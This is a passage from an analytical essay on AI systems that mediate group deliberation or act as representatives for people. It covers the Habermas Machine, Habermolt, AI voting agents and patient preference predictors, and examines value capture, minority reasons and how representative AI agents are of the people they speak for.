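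3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce a few winning statements, which the members then rank themselves. The same voting rule picks the one that goes back to the group.
5. Each member privately criticises that statement, and the machine uses the criticisms to write revised ones. The members rank these too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

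The members never talk to one another. The researchers trained the second model on earlier participants' rankings, much as companies train reward models for assistants. Unlike those models, it also takes a person's written opinion as input, so it can score the same statement differently for different people.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. If one statement would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, it wins, and the rule has a further procedure if none would. The rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

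### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The team collected the data in 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models would write.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, where one member of each group served as the mediator. Mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison had no criticism stage. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter more for a common position.

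Members' own views also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups.

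Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change, so a statement of common ground seems to have helped. The machine may not have been essential, because in an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

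Some systems built since then let people explore one another's experiences, or give an assembly a draft summary to revise, instead of aiming for one agreed statement. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that machines like Tessler's still demand a lot of attention from participants, who have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Its solution is to have AI agents deliberate for them.

### Predicted endorsement as a proxy

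When people deliberate well, they may come to agree because they have heard one another's reasons. The Habermas Machine can't measure that directly, so it uses endorsement, or how strongly members say they agree with a statement, as a proxy. It then uses the second model's predictions as a proxy for endorsement. Members' own rankings partly correct these predictions, but members see only statements that the predictions have already favoured. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up led by Tessler, the simulated election based on these predictions contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed.

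Suppose five residents are discussing whether their town should close its high street to cars. Ana, Ben and Carla want to close it because they think the street would be safer and the air cleaner. Dev and Ella object, mainly because they drive disabled relatives to the doctor's surgery there. The machine drafts three statements:

- **A:** The town should close the street to cars, taking everyone's needs into account.
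- **B:** The town should close the street, but only once disabled people can still be driven to the surgery door.
- **C:** The town should keep the street open and widen the pavements.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla | A | B | C |
| Dev and Ella | B | C | A |

Statement A would beat either B or C by three votes to two, so it wins. Ana and her friends prefer A to B because B's condition might delay the closure. A mentions "everyone's needs" but leaves out Dev and Ella's main reason.

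Another rule would have kept it. If a statement earns 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. B would also win under a rule based only on the least satisfied member, which Tessler's colleagues tried in an earlier system. All three rules are defensible, and somebody has to choose one before the residents write anything.

Dev can still object at the criticism stage, which is the machine's best safeguard against losing a reason like his. In the experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. The revisions also gave minorities more weight. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

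But that analysis placed each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with a proposal. A phrase like "everyone's needs" could move a statement towards Dev and Ella on that scale without mentioning the surgery. A statement can therefore give the minority's position its full weight, or more, while leaving out the reason for it. The protection also depends on Dev explaining himself well in a few minutes. The follow-up warns that the second model may misjudge people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English.

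Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never advocated organising deliberation around consensus. A machine that searches for the most widely acceptable statement could therefore conflict with the kind of discussion he had in mind. Tessler and colleagues reply that a member may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, even if she doesn't agree with everything it says. This is a good defence of a statement that says the residents disagree about access to the surgery, but not of statement A, which hides the disagreement.

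A group can use predicted endorsement without value capture. But suppose a housing cooperative runs all its decisions through an arbiter. Its committee still says it wants members to understand one another, but after a few years it judges every meeting by the endorsement score and drops open discussions because they lower it. That would be application capture, and the committee could end up with high scores even though members no longer know why their neighbours disagree with them.

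### Does text keep what numbers lose?

Language models are an obvious candidate for reducing the loss of detail that Nguyen describes. A model could read every note he types beside a grade and summarise them all, which his university's database can't do.

One reason for optimism is how much a model can read. Tessler and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a newer model could take in a thousand opinions at once. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that models could replace the teams of people who read, sort and condense public comments, at little extra cost for each additional participant. People could then answer in their own words instead of choosing from preset options.

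However, the final statement doesn't get longer when the machine reads more opinions. In the comparison with human mediators, the machine's statements averaged 126 words. Five opinions of 65 words total 325, so a 126-word statement has about two words for every five the members wrote. With a thousand such opinions, or 65,000 words, it would have about one word for every 500. A longer statement would help, but fewer people would read it.

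The statement would also have to be acceptable to a thousand people instead of five. The follow-up concedes that seeking endorsement from large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Like Porter's numbers, such a statement may be widely accepted among strangers only because it leaves out what insiders know.

Model-written summaries may also under-represent minority viewpoints, and Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that this happens often. Yet they say that none of their proposed uses requires AI to make judgements for participants. This is hard to accept for summaries, since deciding that two people's reasons are similar enough to merge is a judgement, and sometimes those two people disagree about it. Summaries are also hard to check, because few people will read a thousand opinions to find out whether the model left out a common reason or invented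 one.

The humanities campaign had no way to track creativity. A language model might help by reading every new colleague's work and applying the same written description of creativity to all of it. But the professors would then depend on the model's interpretation of "creativity", and could end up hiring people whose work the model classified as creative.

One way for designers to reduce the loss is to combine positions in stages. The follow-up suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables in groups of ten, and then combining those groups. A reason that only Dev's table cared about might still be dropped later, but he could look up the statements at each level and find where that happened.

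The other way is to publish several statements. Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) describes Generative Social Choice, a method by Fish and colleagues that does this with a guarantee. If 1,000 people get ten statements, no group of 100 or more should all prefer some other statement to every one on the list. The guarantee relies on the model predicting people's preferences correctly, and it doesn't cover a group of 40. Participants liked the method's statements about as much as ones a language model wrote directly, so their ratings may be a poor test of whether a system represents everyone.

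### Do people adopt the machine's words?

At the end of each round, Tessler and colleagues asked members which text best expressed their current view. Members chose the final group statement in 66.6% of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3%. This is the most direct evidence that people accept an arbiter's wording as their own.

The preference for the group's wording is weaker evidence that the machine changed what members thought. In 60.3% of cases members reported no change in their view, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. If these percentages cover the same answers, then in at least a quarter of all cases a member preferred the group's wording but reported no change in her view. She may just have found it better written than her own five-minute paragraph. People often feel that someone else has put their view better than they could, and such wording can help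 them think.

It can also cut thinking short. Suppose Ella began with a half-formed worry about what happens to a town when its oldest residents stop coming to the centre. She reads a fluent paragraph about access and safety, agrees with it, and stops trying to work out what was bothering her. She would truthfully report that she hasn't changed her mind about the street, but she has accepted a ready-made expression of her view in place of one she was still developing.

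That would be a small step towards capture, and only if the paragraph came to dominate how Ella thought about the town. Nguyen would probably call the result value swamping, because Ella helped to produce the paragraph. The experiments asked people about their views within an hour or so, which is too soon to detect this. A better test would ask them to write down their views again a month later, without showing them the statement. If Ella wrote about the old people again, the machine's paragraph would have done little harm.

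### A compass for the group

The high street example supports a broader argument by Revel and Pénigaud that a group's collective will is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about what the group wants apart from some procedure for finding out. One reason is that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Another is that people's preferences depend on how they are asked. Someone may vote one way in secret and another in public, and neither vote is obviously her real preference.

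They conclude that an arbiter can offer only a "reasonable representation" of what a group wants. This representation responds to real changes in people's views, but it is still an interpretation and can be wrong. The group should therefore use it as a guide rather than a binding decision. A government that claimed to have calculated exactly what the people want could dismiss its opponents as enemies of their own will. Enríquez and colleagues likewise want language models kept separate from formal decisions.

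A group that follows this advice uses the statement as a controlled proxy. The residents could read statement A, notice what it leaves out, and send it back. This takes some discipline, because a council under pressure may find it convenient to quote an official-looking statement that 80% of residents endorsed.

Revel and Pénigaud also propose a different kind of tool, the AI Reflector. It would first question each person about her opinion, perhaps offering opposing arguments or other people's experiences. It would then describe what the group agrees on and where its members can't be reconciled. Revel and Pénigaud want to find out whether it could do this without predicting anyone's ranking. A report on the high street could then include the surgery even if most residents preferred to leave it out.

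Even without the score, the model would still select which disagreements to mention, and the residents would know even less about how it did so. Revel and Pénigaud accept this drawback, since they rate the Habermas Machine as somewhat interpretable and their own proposal as not interpretable. People can at least criticise an explicit voting rule, as the points in the high street example show.

### The people who lose

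Even a good statement won't satisfy everyone, and a town still has to decide whether to close its street. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Collective Decisions* that this consent depends less on the outcome than on whether people think the process was fair. They built a system to strengthen losers' consent.

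An AI interviewer talks to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. A language model then predicts how strongly each of them would support a proposal, such as a higher minimum wage, and places them on a chart. Before seeing the decision, users can correct their own position and must look at three people with different predicted views. They can also listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences.

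The researchers tested the system on 181 people recruited online, varying whether they did the interview and whether they saw the chart. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and felt they understood other people better. They didn't become consistently more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and hearing opposing views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

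This system keeps detail that a group statement discards. If Dev had recorded an interview, Ana could hear him describe taking his mother to the surgery, regardless of the official summary. The system resembles the letter of recommendation, which keeps the description attached to the code. The predicted level of support is still a single number from 0 to 100, but people can check it against the person's own account.

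Perceived legitimacy is also a proxy. People can accept an unfair decision because someone presented it well, and a council that judged its consultations by how content the losers felt might spend money on better recordings instead of better access to the surgery. Revel and Pénigaud warn about using AI to justify political outcomes after the fact. The 181 participants had little at stake, so the experiment can't show whether Dev would accept the decision after a winter of pushing a wheelchair from the car park.

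### Practice at deliberating

The previous objections concern the statement or the decision, but Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) worry more about what happens to the participants. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, they argue that deliberation builds seven capacities that weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. By vulnerability they mean being able to share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in others' experiences.

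They borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which involves taking the tool away and seeing what people can still do. Someone who has trained with an abacus gets better at arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements her ability. A tool competes with an ability if using it leaves people less able to do the task on their own. They think the Habermas Machine competes, because its users never have to face anyone they disagree with. They also find it hard to call the process deliberation.

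The criticism is fair about dialogue but too broad about some of the other capacities. Members of Tessler's groups had to state an opinion, give reasons and explain what was wrong with a draft, which is more than most voters do. But they did not practise answering an angry neighbour or working out together what a conversation had meant. One facilitator told the DemocracyNext team that sorting a group's ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others had seen groups lose energy when AI took over that work.

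Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have applied Krakauer's test to few of these tools, so they mostly reason about the likely effects. They cite an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading performed worse once the help was removed. Deliberating with others is a different skill, and people who would never attend an assembly can't lose abilities they weren't going to practise there, so an AI arbiter may be better for them than a survey.

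The worry matters for value capture because a group needs these abilities to review a statement that no longer fits. If the residents have always let an arbiter find their common ground, they may not know how to start reviewing its statement when it seems wrong.

Other uses of AI leave more of the work to people. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-person citizens' assembly deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, a tool called Dembrane gave each member a summary in their own language, which a facilitator had already reviewed, and the group could use the summaries as a starting point for revisions. In Japan, assembly members have used an app called Cartographer after hearing from experts. Each member enters what they think and what they don't yet understand, and they look at the answers together before they start talking.

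Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, points out that even this kind of help shapes what people think they believe, through the order of the system's questions and the wording of its summaries. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which a system writes a coherent view for someone and she takes it for her own. A member who gets her summary before the discussion can at least find out whether it holds up when another member asks her what she means.

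## AI representatives that deliberate or vote for people

An AI representative deliberates or votes in place of a particular person. She doesn't have to take part at all, whereas an AI arbiter still needs people to turn up, write opinions and criticise drafts. The representative also acts in her name, unlike an assistant that only advises her. To do this it needs some record of what she thinks, and she may come to treat that record as her own view.

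### From digital twins to language agents

César Hidalgo thought of augmented democracy in January 2018 and presented it in a TED talk. He explains in *Augmented Democracy* that each citizen would have a "digital twin", software that predicts how she would vote on every bill before parliament. The twin would learn from questionnaires, from her corrections when it got a vote wrong and, if she agreed, from data on what she reads and buys. Hidalgo proposed unofficial, non-binding experiments and said the technology wasn't yet good enough for competent twins.

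He wants twins because people have little attention to spare. Madrid has let residents decide how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals receive more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, a project that asks citizens about bills in the Senate still gets only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested language models in this role in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They found that adding the models' predictions to a sample of people gave a better estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. That would be useful to a pollster, but such an estimate can be accurate even if it gets many individuals wrong. Lavi goes further in *One Person, One Bot* (2025) and imagines that every citizen has an agent that votes on every bill, and decides how much freedom to give it and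 when to step in.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, asked what would make such an agent a good representative. They start with a procedure that turns what people say into a decision. Each participant gets a payoff from the decision, which depends on her preferences. An agent represents her well if, for every procedure under consideration:

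expected payoffs when she speaks = expected payoffs when the agent speaks

The agent doesn't have to use her words, as long as the results are equally good for the people involved.

The researchers tried this with data from the Habermas Machine, covering 2,290 people in 1,662 discussions. Models replaced members only in the step where they criticise a draft statement. One member had warned that a severe tax would drive wealthy people abroad. Working from his earlier opinion, a model wrote that it agreed with the draft but that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave. When trained models wrote the criticisms for one member or for the whole group, the predicted payoffs fell little or not at all.

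In a separate automated comparison, good and poor agents scored about the same when they replaced only one member. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. If so, an agent representing someone with an unusual view could pass the test partly because the mediator would have ignored her criticisms anyway. The definition also gives each person one set of preferences for the whole process, so it doesn't allow for people changing their minds. This matters less for the intended use, since Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate discussions and don't propose them as substitutes for people.

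### How Habermolt works

In 2026 Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and three colleagues built *Habermolt*, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. A user's agent interviews her in a chat and saves what it learns as a free-text memory. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory of her seems sufficient. It then writes a short opinion on her behalf without consulting her. If she sends it to a particular deliberation, it interviews her about that topic first.

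The agents don't talk to one another. Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing. The agent then ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's views, and the site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. There are no rounds, so when a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents next adjust their rankings.

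A user can edit anything her agent has produced, including its memory, and the site immediately recalculates the result. She can also tell the agent what is wrong with an opinion and ask for a new one. Once a week she gets an email about the agent's recent action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent her.

### What the deployment found

By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic, with average similarity within a deliberation of 0.745 versus 0.649 (the maximum is 1). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more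 distinctive opinions. The models may have been filling gaps with their own tendencies.

The instructions probably made the agents sound more certain than their users. An agent had to state a clear position in its first sentence, and could not use "however" or present both sides. It could say that its user had no clear position, but could not express a view the user held with reservations. Some users put the reservations back. One changed a description of AI from "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and others added considerations that the agent had left out.

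To test how well the site combines opinions, the researchers compared its method with nine others in ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. The site's method produced the statements that best represented the agents' positions, but the judges gave these statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents' positions less well. The researchers did not ask the users which statement they preferred.

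Revision was the weakest part. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 revised one. When a user did, the site had no way to identify whether she had changed her mind or was fixing the agent's mistake. Correcting the agent's memory affected only its future opinions, so if it had made the same mistake in 20 earlier deliberations, she would have had to find and fix each one.

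These results don't show that people would neglect an agent whose votes counted, because, as Low and Duys point out in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, people won't bother to check an agent if the outcome changes nothing. They also describe how an agent can influence its user before it has written anything. A parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if her agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

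### Ballots for absent voters

Agents could also fill in ballots for people who would otherwise not vote. In *Generative AI voting* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. The data came from three US national elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend a public budget. They gave language models descriptions of real voters, asked the models to vote, and compared the results with the voters' own ballots.

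The ballots agreed 84.5% of the time in the US elections, which had two options. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, agreement was only 5.68% for the actual vote and 28% for a hypothetical one in an earlier survey. The researchers measured agreement by comparing the options in pairs. The models were small or are now old, so newer ones might do better.

The collective results matched much more closely, especially under proportional counting rules. One such rule divides the budget equally among the voters and lets each person's share pay only for projects she voted for. Under such rules, AI and human voting outcomes agreed by 69.9% on average. Individual errors can cancel out. If one agent wrongly votes for a playground and another wrongly votes against it, the total is right even though both agents misrepresented their voters.

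Majumdar and colleagues also found that AI ballots did more good when they replaced people who were likely to abstain than when they replaced voters at random. They identified likely abstainers by weak digital skills, low political engagement or distrust of institutions. But all of these people had voted, since the comparison required their real ballots. People who actually abstain may be harder to predict.

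### What people thought of being represented

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to compare three ways of contributing to a policy. Each policy divided a budget among four priorities on a topic such as privacy or deepfakes. In one, participants joined a discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

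On average, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The researchers calculate that the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But the 68% matches the results of one satisfaction questionnaire, and on the ratings out of 10 the representatives closed only about half the gap. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the representatives with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried.

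People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them, so people can still change their minds when an agent takes their place. The interview may have made them think, and they were presumably following the discussion, since they rated it as it went along. But some of the change may be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The averages also don't show whether people moved towards what their agents had said.

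In 6,000 further discussions between agents representing simulated people, the final budget was about 2.5 percentage points closer to what a person wanted when her agent stated preferences as numbers than when it avoided numbers. A person who wants influence therefore has a reason to put her concerns into percentages, even if she cares about privacy in a way that percentages don't express. Agents also did better when instructed to be less cooperative.

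### The argument from fixed profiles

People can like their agents and still lose something by sending them. The argument for this has four premises:

1. To speak for someone who is absent, an agent needs an explicit profile of her views.
2. The profile records views she held before the deliberation.
3. Taking part would have changed some of those views.
4. If she then defers to the agent about what she thinks, the profile governs.

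So the agent keeps acting in her name on views she would have given up, and eventually those views shape what she believes she wants.

Suppose Carla supports closing her town's high street to cars because she wants cleaner air. If she went to a meeting, she would hear Dev describe driving his mother to the surgery, and would decide that the street should close only if disabled people could still reach the door by car. She sends an agent instead, and it votes for closure without conditions, as she would have done before the meeting. Later she reads in her profile that she "puts clean air first". That sounds right to her, and when the council asks about parking, she consults the profile instead of thinking the question through.

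Carla now meets the conditions for value capture. Her views were still developing, an outside system put them into explicit words, and those words have come to dominate her thinking about the town. If she had read the profile and disagreed with it, the agent would have represented her badly, but it wouldn't have captured her values.

The evidence supports some of these premises better than others. Habermolt's agents have explicit profiles, but one of Hidalgo's twins might work from shopping data that nobody could read as a statement of values. Deliberation changes only some views. The online citizens' assembly that used the Habermas Machine, for example, shifted its views on prisons but not on Brexit.

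The claim about deference has the least support. The 83 Habermolt users who never revised an opinion may have deferred to their agents, agreed with them or forgotten about the site. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from a book hopeful about such agents, warns that people who believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose "any sense of personal conviction", but it does not measure how often this happens.

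### Why better prediction doesn't solve the problem

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions for Carla and correctly predicts her present view with probability a. Taking part in a deliberation would reverse her view with probability c. If the two are independent, the chance that the agent matches the view she would have reached is:

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

If deliberation would change her mind on one question in five, c is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

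| Accuracy about her present views | Match with the views she would have reached |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% |

Even a perfect predictor of her present views gets a fifth of the questions wrong, the fifth on which going to the meeting would have changed her mind.

Deference would also hide the agent's errors. If Carla adopts the opinions in her profile as her own, her agent will appear 100% accurate when compared with her survey answers.

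A designer could have the agent predict what Carla would think after deliberating. If people like her usually change their minds when they hear about access to the surgery, the agent might vote for the condition. The town might get a better decision, but Carla could fairly complain that the agent had voted for something she doesn't believe. She would also still know nothing about Dev's mother.

### Two voters and a patient

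The argument is weak when applied to someone who would never have gone to the meeting. Suppose Carla's neighbour Tom always ignores local votes. He wouldn't have heard Dev anyway, so the agent doesn't take away a chance to change his mind, and if it is roughly right about what he needs, the council will take some account of it. But if Tom has no view on the street, the agent should abstain. And if he stays away because he distrusts the council, a vote in his name would count him as taking part in a process he is protesting against.

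Carla's case is the strongest, because the agent replaced a meeting she would have attended. Her neighbours also lost the chance to question her. *Habermolt* acknowledges that most of the change deliberation is supposed to produce in people now happens among agents, while their users are absent. Low and Duys accept that people sharpen their views by arguing, and that they may lose this skill if they send agents instead. An agent could reduce the loss by telling Carla which meetings include people whose experience differs from hers, and leaving those for her to attend.

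Around a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when doctors need an important one, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A relative then often has to judge what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives often get this wrong and find it very stressful. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model could help by predicting which treatment the patient would choose. Developers would adapt the model to her using material such as her own writing.

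The argument from fixed profiles fails when the patient can't deliberate, because the model isn't keeping her from deliberating and she can't defer to its account of her. Someone who has lived with an illness for a year may have changed her mind about what she can bear, so an old profile may still be a poor guide, but that is a reason to use recent evidence.

Annoni raises a different objection, that acting on an accurate prediction doesn't respect a patient's autonomy. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, he holds that autonomy involves taking part in a decision as well as getting the right treatment. He also argues that if acting on a patient's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a placebo to a competent patient who would probably have approved.

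Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that what respect requires depends on the circumstances. A competent patient's current choice comes first. If she can't choose, doctors should look for instructions she left in advance, then for the values she held when she could still decide. The model would assist, rather than replace, the relatives and doctors who apply those values.

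The dispute depends partly on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes two conceptions. If autonomy means forming and expressing a decision, neither a prediction nor a relative's guess supports it. If it means receiving treatment that fits one's own preferences, better predictions help. Since somebody has to decide for the patient, Earp and colleagues have the better case for using a prediction, even if Annoni is right that it can't restore her part in the decision.

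Their defence doesn't apply to Carla, because she can still decide for herself, and they themselves rank a person's current choice above any prediction of it. A patient who recovers from delirium can also decide for herself again, so her doctors should ask what she wants before showing her what the model predicted.

### Politicians, scarce attention and second thoughts

Defenders of AI representatives can point out that elected politicians already decide for people, and know much less about them. A member of parliament may have only a vote every few years and some opinion polls to go on, while an agent could have hours of conversation with each person and accept corrections at any time. But politicians don't usually claim to report what each voter thinks, so Carla can disagree with her MP without wondering which of them is right about her own opinions. Her MP can also listen to Dev, change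 his mind and explain why, and she can vote against him if she isn't persuaded.

A better reply is that nobody has enough attention to study every bill, budget and tenants' rule that affects her, so for most decisions the alternative to an agent is not participating at all. An agent that handles 200 minor votes might also leave Carla time for the meeting about the high street. This helps only if she goes, and she has less reason to go if the agent seems to be working well.

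Regular revision might also make people think more. Someone who reads that she regards AI as "essential" and changes it to "supporting" has deliberated a little about her values, which an ordinary ballot would never have prompted her to do. Hidalgo asks whether stated preferences should have an expiry date. An agent that had to interview Carla again each year, without first showing her last year's answers, would give her a chance to notice that she had changed. Since so few Habermolt users revised anything, an optional email doesn't seem to be enough.

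### Whether the person corrects the agent

Agreement between a person and her agent doesn't show which of them has influenced the other. Suppose Carla would rate her support for closing the street without conditions at 60 out of 100, while her profile implies 80. If the two match a year later, the agent's accuracy score will be perfect whether both are at 60 or both are at 80. A match at 60 would mean she had corrected the agent, but a match at 80 could mean that the agent had changed her view or that something else had, such as buying a bicycle.

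To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record people's views before they have agents. They could then randomly assign some people to agents with profiles they can read, some to agents with hidden profiles, and some to no agent. Another group would attend the deliberations themselves. Several months later, everyone would answer the original questions again without seeing a profile. If people who had read their profiles moved towards them more than the others did, the profiles probably influenced them. Researchers could use the group that attended to estimate how much deliberation changes people's views.

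Researchers could also plant small errors in the profiles, if participants agreed in advance and got an explanation afterwards. For example, a profile might say that Carla opposes any exceptions for cars when she had said she wasn't sure. If most people corrected such errors, they would be in control of their agents. But if they left the errors in and later repeated them as their own opinions, the agents would be shaping their views.

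A working platform could collect weaker evidence of the same kind. *Habermolt* suggests letting users mark a correction as either "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind". The platform could also ask users for their reason. Carla might mention Dev's mother, or she might only be able to repeat what her profile says about clean air.
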